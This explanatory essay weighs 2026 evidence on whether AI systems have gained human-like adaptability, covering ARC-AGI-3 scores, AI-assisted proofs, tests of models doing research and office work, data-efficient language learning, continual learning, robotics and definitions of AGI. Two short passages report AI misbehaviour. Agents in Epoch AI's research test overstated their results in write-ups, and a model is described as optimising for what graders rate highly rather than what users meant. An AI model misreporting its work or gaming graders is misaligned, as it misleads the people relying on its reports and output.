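The foundation says that humans can solve all the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. The human figure for each level excludes people who never completed that level, so the machine is compared only with people who succeeded.

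### From half a percent to full marks

When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Perfect play on the first levels alone would have earned more than ten times that. Eight months later, a model scored 100%.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard setup | With the company's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
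| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | by December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The July score comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and the September scores come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize). *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the scores for GPT-6.2 Astra. The figure for Fable 5.2 comes from *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives it as 81.2%. The Gemini scores are also from *ARC Prize 2026*.

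The two setups differ in what the model retains. These models reason privately before each move. In the standard setup, they lose that reasoning after the move and keep only the notes they wrote. The adapter preserves the reasoning, and the software condenses the record when it gets too long. OpenAI had noticed the effect in July, and described turning on these two features for GPT-5.6 Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With the features on, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

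The standard score is better for comparing companies, but the adapted score seems to be the better measure of what the models can do. The foundation has good reason to distrust added software, because a clever engineer can put the solution into it. When its researchers tried a hand-built program with Claude Opus 4.6, the model's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on one game and stayed at 0% on another, because the engineers had supplied a strategy that happened to suit the first game. The adapter supplies no strategy and works for any long task. A person who forgot their train of thought after every move would also do badly.

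Zeng and colleagues had also got 99% on the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, without changing any model's weights. Their software has the model write the rules of the game as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to simulate and plan moves. GPT-6 Astra did something similar without being told to. ARC Prize found that it invented its own shorthand for the state of each game and wrote the mechanics down as logical rules. Marcus, who has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, called this "extraordinarily" vindicating.

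Practice may explain part of the rise. The foundation thinks companies' models were trained, intentionally or not, on many puzzles like those in its two earlier tests. While solving one of these puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 correctly assumed, without being told, that the number 3 stood for green. A company could also generate thousands of games that resemble ARC-AGI-3 and train a model on them. The private games are deliberately different from the public ones, which limits how much this would help. The human players had presumably played video games before, so they had practice too.

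These results are a serious problem for the claim that machines can't cope with the unfamiliar. In March, someone could have cited scores below 1% as evidence that computers lacked the adaptability that natural selection produced. By September, that evidence was gone. The published explanations for the change involve memory and reasoning, and none involves a new discovery in genetics or neuroscience.

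### Problems that nobody had solved

Training on similar examples is a weaker explanation for success on open problems in mathematics, because nobody had an answer that could leak into the training text. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which concerns networks that stay in one piece if you remove any single link. In every such network, you can choose closed loops so that each link lies on exactly two of them. In a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces work because every edge borders two faces.

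In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the points where a certain function equals zero. Those points determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Faisal mentions an OpenAI proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves when something pushes it. Fable 5.2 also solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

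Mathematicians had failed to settle these questions, so the proofs can't have been copied. But the questions were of a favourable kind, stated exactly and with a definite way to tell whether an answer is right. Marcus expected Astra to do best in such "verifiable domains" and to have trouble with open-ended tasks. The ARC Prize team makes a similar distinction. According to Faisal, it accepts that AI can now work exhaustively through problems once people have formalised them, and it is building ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, to test whether machines can come up with new ideas.

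### Can a model invent a better way to train models?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of invention by Epoch AI. Epoch AI chose a training method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. It then asked AI agents that had never seen the paper on this method to find an equally large improvement of their own. The agents could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups.

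This is the clearest failure among the results of 2026, although one example is weak evidence. Epoch AI compared the agents with a paper whose method had worked, but most human attempts at a new training method fail too. A fairer comparison would give the same task, budget and time to competent researchers who hadn't read the paper. The two models also came out before the ones that proved the Riemann hypothesis and got full marks on ARC-AGI-3. Epoch AI tried two newer models, but they had already been exposed to the method, so the test couldn't measure whether they would have invented it. Even with that advantage, they didn't fully solve the task.

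The difference between a proof and a training method may be how quickly errors show up. A computer can catch a wrong step in a proof at once, but an idea about training can look promising for days before it turns out to depend on a lucky choice of settings. The inventor therefore needs judgement about which idea deserves another experiment. Evolution worked without such judgement, through an enormous number of trials that an agent with a few thousand dollars can't afford.

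### Work that nobody has turned into a test

Epoch AI has also tried to have AI models do its staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. An earlier attempt had failed at every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a repeat of the exercise with six models, including the newest two, and none reached the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

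Part of the difficulty seems to be knowing what somebody wants. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty with "what did the user want me to do". This partly resembles the weakness Jaeger predicted, in which a machine solves every well-defined problem but can't tell which one matters. However, ARC-AGI-3 requires players to discover the goal as well as the rules, so these models can work out an unstated aim when a game has one. An employer's aims are vaguer and conflict with each other, and there may be no clear signal that they have been met.

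Jaeger attributed the weakness to machines having nothing to lose. Mowshowitz instead thinks Astra is very good at producing what an automatic grader will rate highly, which isn't always what the user meant. If so, training rewarded the wrong thing, and a developer could correct that without making the machine mortal. He found other models better at doing what the user meant, which also points to training as the cause.

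New employees often disappoint at first too, but they improve because they remember last month's corrections. Whether a machine can do the same matters a great deal.

### How much does a learner need to hear?

A child hears between two and seven million words a year, which adds up to fewer than 100 million by the age of 13. Llama 3 was trained on about 11 trillion words, at least 110,000 times as many. This difference is among the strongest reasons to think that children inherit something important.

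BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests how well language models can learn from roughly the amount of language a child receives. Entrants may train on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in the stricter category. Among other things, the organisers test whether a model rates a grammatical sentence as more probable than an ungrammatical one that differs by a word or two. In the first year, the winning models outscored some that had trained on trillions of words. The best of the 31 entries in 2024 was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words.

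So a network with no inborn grammar can learn most of the grammar that these tests cover from about as many words as a child hears. This is evidence against the idea that human genes must supply grammar. But the organisers also found a strong relationship between how much computation entrants used and how well their models did. Many teams got more out of their small text by training on it repeatedly, which children can't do. For the 2025 competition, the organisers limited entrants to ten passes. The winning models also don't hold a conversation, plan a journey or explain a joke as a 13-year-old can. A small text seems to teach a model the form of a language but far too little of the knowledge and reasoning that large models get from much larger texts.

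Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, objects that words are the wrong thing to count. A common estimate is that each eye sends the brain about ten million bits a second. By the age of four, a child has been awake for roughly 16,000 hours, or 5.8 × 10⁷ seconds, which gives

2 × 10⁷ × 5.8 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bits,

or about 145 trillion bytes. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, come to 60 trillion. By this measure the four-year-old has had more data than the model. Newborn chicks raised with a single object showed the same thing on a smaller scale.

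The objection is fair for vision, but it explains less about language and reasoning. Most of those bytes are redundant, because one moment looks much like the next. Children who are blind from birth also learn to talk and reason well, with a small fraction of the data. They still have touch, hearing and people who answer them, and any of those may help. But their success makes it unlikely that visual data makes up for the trillions of words that language models get and children don't.

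Once trained, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than most people to master a new game, though its earlier training made this possible. Results from a much smaller system suggest that such training needn't take trillions of words. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's earlier test of grid puzzles. The winning entry of 2025 had scored 24% with a model more than 50 times as large. The small model can't do anything else, so it isn't a general intelligence, but its score shows that some of the ability to solve unfamiliar puzzles doesn't come from training on internet text.

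For the argument about biology, the shortage of data matters most where engineers can't get more. They found enough text to make up for how many examples a model needs, but nobody has a comparable record of touch, such as what a person feels when tightening a bolt.

### Learning that lasts

In-context learning doesn't change a model's weights. Whatever the model learns about a game goes into its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, and the model can use that information only while it remains there.

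Written notes have become a surprisingly effective form of memory for agents. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry built on an open model with 176 billion weights, made to fit on a single graphics card. Its agents try short series of moves and save what they learn to files: rules they have confirmed, guesses they have ruled out, and small programs they may need again. When the context window fills up, they continue from the files. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. Frieder had full access to the model's weights but didn't train them on the test games.

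Models can also carry notes from one attempt to the next. Epoch AI had models play a board game ten times. *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* (Ou) reports that two versions of Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially, almost as much as human players did. Outside testers can't normally change the weights of such models, so the improvement presumably came from written records of earlier games.

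But ten games require far less learning than ten years in a job. A notebook works well for facts and rules, which people can write down, and less well for skills they can't put into words, such as riding a bicycle. A long notebook also takes time to search, and each entry has to be useful to a reader who remembers nothing else about the day it was written.

Changing the weights would avoid these problems, and researchers can do it. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model write study notes about a passage and then trained it on them. Once the model had learned to write better notes, it could answer 47% of questions about a passage without access to the text, up from 33%. But as it studied more passages, it lost some of what it had learned from earlier ones.

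Such forgetting can be severe. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin and colleagues at Meta, 2025) reports that when a model learned new facts by ordinary training, its score on an older set of questions fell by 89%. A model with a large store of separate memory slots learned just as many facts, and its score fell by only 11%, when training changed only the few slots that a new fact used far more than other text did. The result is encouraging, but the test used simple facts, and an 11% loss would be unacceptable if it happened every time a machine learned a new part of its job.

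Letting a model learn from its users also raises practical problems. A company serves millions of people with copies of the same weights. If the model learned from each of them, the company would have to store a different version for every user and check that none had learned anything dangerous. Some teams in the ARC competitions use a compromise called test-time training, adjusting the weights while the model works on a puzzle. This helped one team reach 53.5% on the first ARC test in 2024, but the adjustments are made for that puzzle and don't add up to lasting learning.

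Continual learning is therefore the strongest remaining evidence for the biological argument. Every mammal learns continually, while the leading AI systems of late 2026 mostly rely on notes instead. This doesn't show that engineers need to find out how mammals do it. Meta developed its method by asking which weights a new fact needs, and it is quite possible that better note-taking will make the problem less important.

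### Could a robot keep up with a mouse?

Robots have begun to load dishwashers, one of the tasks that Zador thought beyond machines in 2019. In January 2026, the American company Figure showed a humanoid robot that walked around a kitchen and emptied and reloaded a dishwasher in about four minutes, without a person controlling it. One successful demonstration doesn't show that the robot is reliable enough for a household, where it would have to work every evening with whatever dishes were in the sink.

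More surprisingly, language models have started to control robots. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can do this even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for. Robots it controlled solved a puzzle cube, unscrewed a bottle cap and drew a picture of a robot. On RoboDojo, a test in which a simulated two-armed robot works from camera images, it beat most of the systems built specially for robots. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on another robotics test, Ember-0, where the previous best was 20%. Mowshowitz concludes that robotics is "quickly falling to the bitter lesson," the idea that general methods that scale with computing power eventually outperform methods built on human knowledge of a field.

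Models that had learned mainly from text and pictures contributed more to robot control than Moravec's explanation would predict, since he attributed the difficulty of movement to the billion years of evolution behind it. Much of the difficulty in using a robot's hand seems to lie in knowing what the objects are and what to do next, which the models had already learned.

A system that scores 41% still fails most of the time. The tests also leave out most of what makes a mouse impressive. A mouse feeds itself, keeps warm, escapes from cats and repairs its own injuries, and it soon walks nearly as well as before after losing a toe. Anyone who defines AGI by the abilities of a mouse as well as those of a mathematician can reasonably say machines have a long way to go. However, the score on Ember-0 doubled in one step, so it would be unwise to assume the gap will last.

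### What the critics would do instead

*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) makes the strongest recent case that current AI isn't adaptable. They say that a model, once deployed, learns "essentially *nothing*". If the world changes, engineers have to collect new data and build a new model, so the learning happens in the company rather than in the machine. A toddler with a new toy, by contrast, may try it out, watch another child, listen to an adult or imagine what it could do, and doesn't need to be told when to switch between these.

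One proposal is for a machine with three parts. System A learns by observing, as babies do with faces. At six months they can tell both individual monkeys and individual people apart, but by nine months they have specialised in people. System B learns by acting, as infants do when they roll, crawl and then walk, without at first copying how adults move. System M selects which kind of learning to use at any moment and what to attend to, which engineers do in today's AI companies.

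The proposed way to build such a system is modelled on evolution and development. An inner loop simulates a life, in which Systems A and B learn. An outer loop adjusts System M and the starting states of A and B so that later lives go better. This would copy the two-level process that produced animals without copying any particular gene or brain region.

The description of deployed models was accurate for their weights in March 2026 and mostly still is, but it no longer describes well what the models can do. Over ten rounds of a board game, the best of them now gain almost as much from experience as people do. ARC-AGI-3 also requires a player to keep switching between exploring and carrying out a plan, and models learned to do this without a separate System M. Each step of the proposed remedy's outer loop takes at least one complete simulated life, the same requirement that made Cotra's genome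 estimate of the computation needed so high. That much computation might be worthwhile if notes and ordinary training stop producing improvements. Dupoux and colleagues present the remedy as a roadmap and don't yet have a machine that beats the existing ones.

In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) accepts that large models cover an enormous range of tasks but thinks scale has only turned narrow intelligence into "broader narrow intelligence". He thinks reaching AGI also requires a system that can adapt to a new task without a person retuning it and can change its own structure. He sees partial progress on the first ability and almost none on the second. For example, a language model can't turn into a decision tree, a simple chain of yes-or-no questions, when a problem would suit one.

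Kriuk proposes measuring progress by counting hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training, such as how far to adjust the weights at each step. A fully adaptive system would need none. He admits that no such system exists, but he thinks several methods could lead to one, including evolutionary search, networks that grow and prune themselves, and compact codes for development like those in embryos.

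Kriuk holds machines to a higher standard than people. An adult facing the same problem draws the decision tree on paper, without needing a new kind of brain. A language model can do the equivalent by writing and running a short program, as the best players of ARC-AGI-3 did. Counting settings is also a strange way to compare machines with animals. A brain has a great many settings too, and the animal isn't made more adaptable by having them chosen by natural selection instead of an engineer. Kriuk is right that people still do a lot of tuning, but AI agents are taking over some of it. Owen and Bye note that models can already create training data and optimise whatever measure they are given.

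The designers of ARC-AGI-3 made a related criticism when they launched it. They wrote that AI reasoning works only where a model knows the subject well and gets exact feedback, whereas human reasoning isn't bound by knowledge of a subject. The claim about human reasoning is too generous. In a classic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. Only about one person in ten gets it right when the cards show letters and numbers, but about three quarters do when the rule is that you must be old enough to drink beer, although the logic is the same. The claim about AI has held up better outside games than in them, since models do worst at work where nobody can say exactly what a right answer would be.

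### Has AGI already arrived?

Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang announced the arrival of AGI without defining it. In *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, Marcus notes that Elon Musk went further and took Astra as evidence of the singularity, the point at which technological change is supposed to escape human control. Marcus accuses people who make such claims of the fallacy of composition, assuming that what is true of a part must be true of the whole. A model that is brilliant at mathematics may not be brilliant in general.

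He is right about the inference. But the point becomes harder to use against the models as the list of parts grows to include unfamiliar games, programming, physics and, to some extent, robots.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that you can do with a computer. He excludes physical work, dealing with people and most whole jobs. Even so, he calls Fable 5.2 only "almost" AGI, because it still falls well behind people at important parts of many tasks. He adds that these gaps are no longer simple errors and have become hard to describe.

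OpenAI's charter sets a higher bar, defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out that Astra's scores on puzzle games don't settle whether it meets this definition, and that OpenAI published no result for the model on GDPval, its test of professional tasks. Hong's trials at Epoch AI are small, but they measure something much closer to what the charter describes, and all six models fell short.

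The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. GPT-6.2 Astra has met that standard for short games with a few keys. It hasn't met it for a trade that takes an apprentice three years to learn, and a system that starts each day with only its notes from earlier work may not be able to. Someone who accepts this definition can consistently say that the models are superhuman at some kinds of learning and that AGI hasn't arrived.

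Agreeing on a definition wouldn't end the argument, either. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still disagree widely about when AGI will come. Some expect better notes, more practice and larger models to close the remaining gaps within a few years. Others think that lasting memory or original ideas will require a new principle, and a few of those expect to find it in biology.
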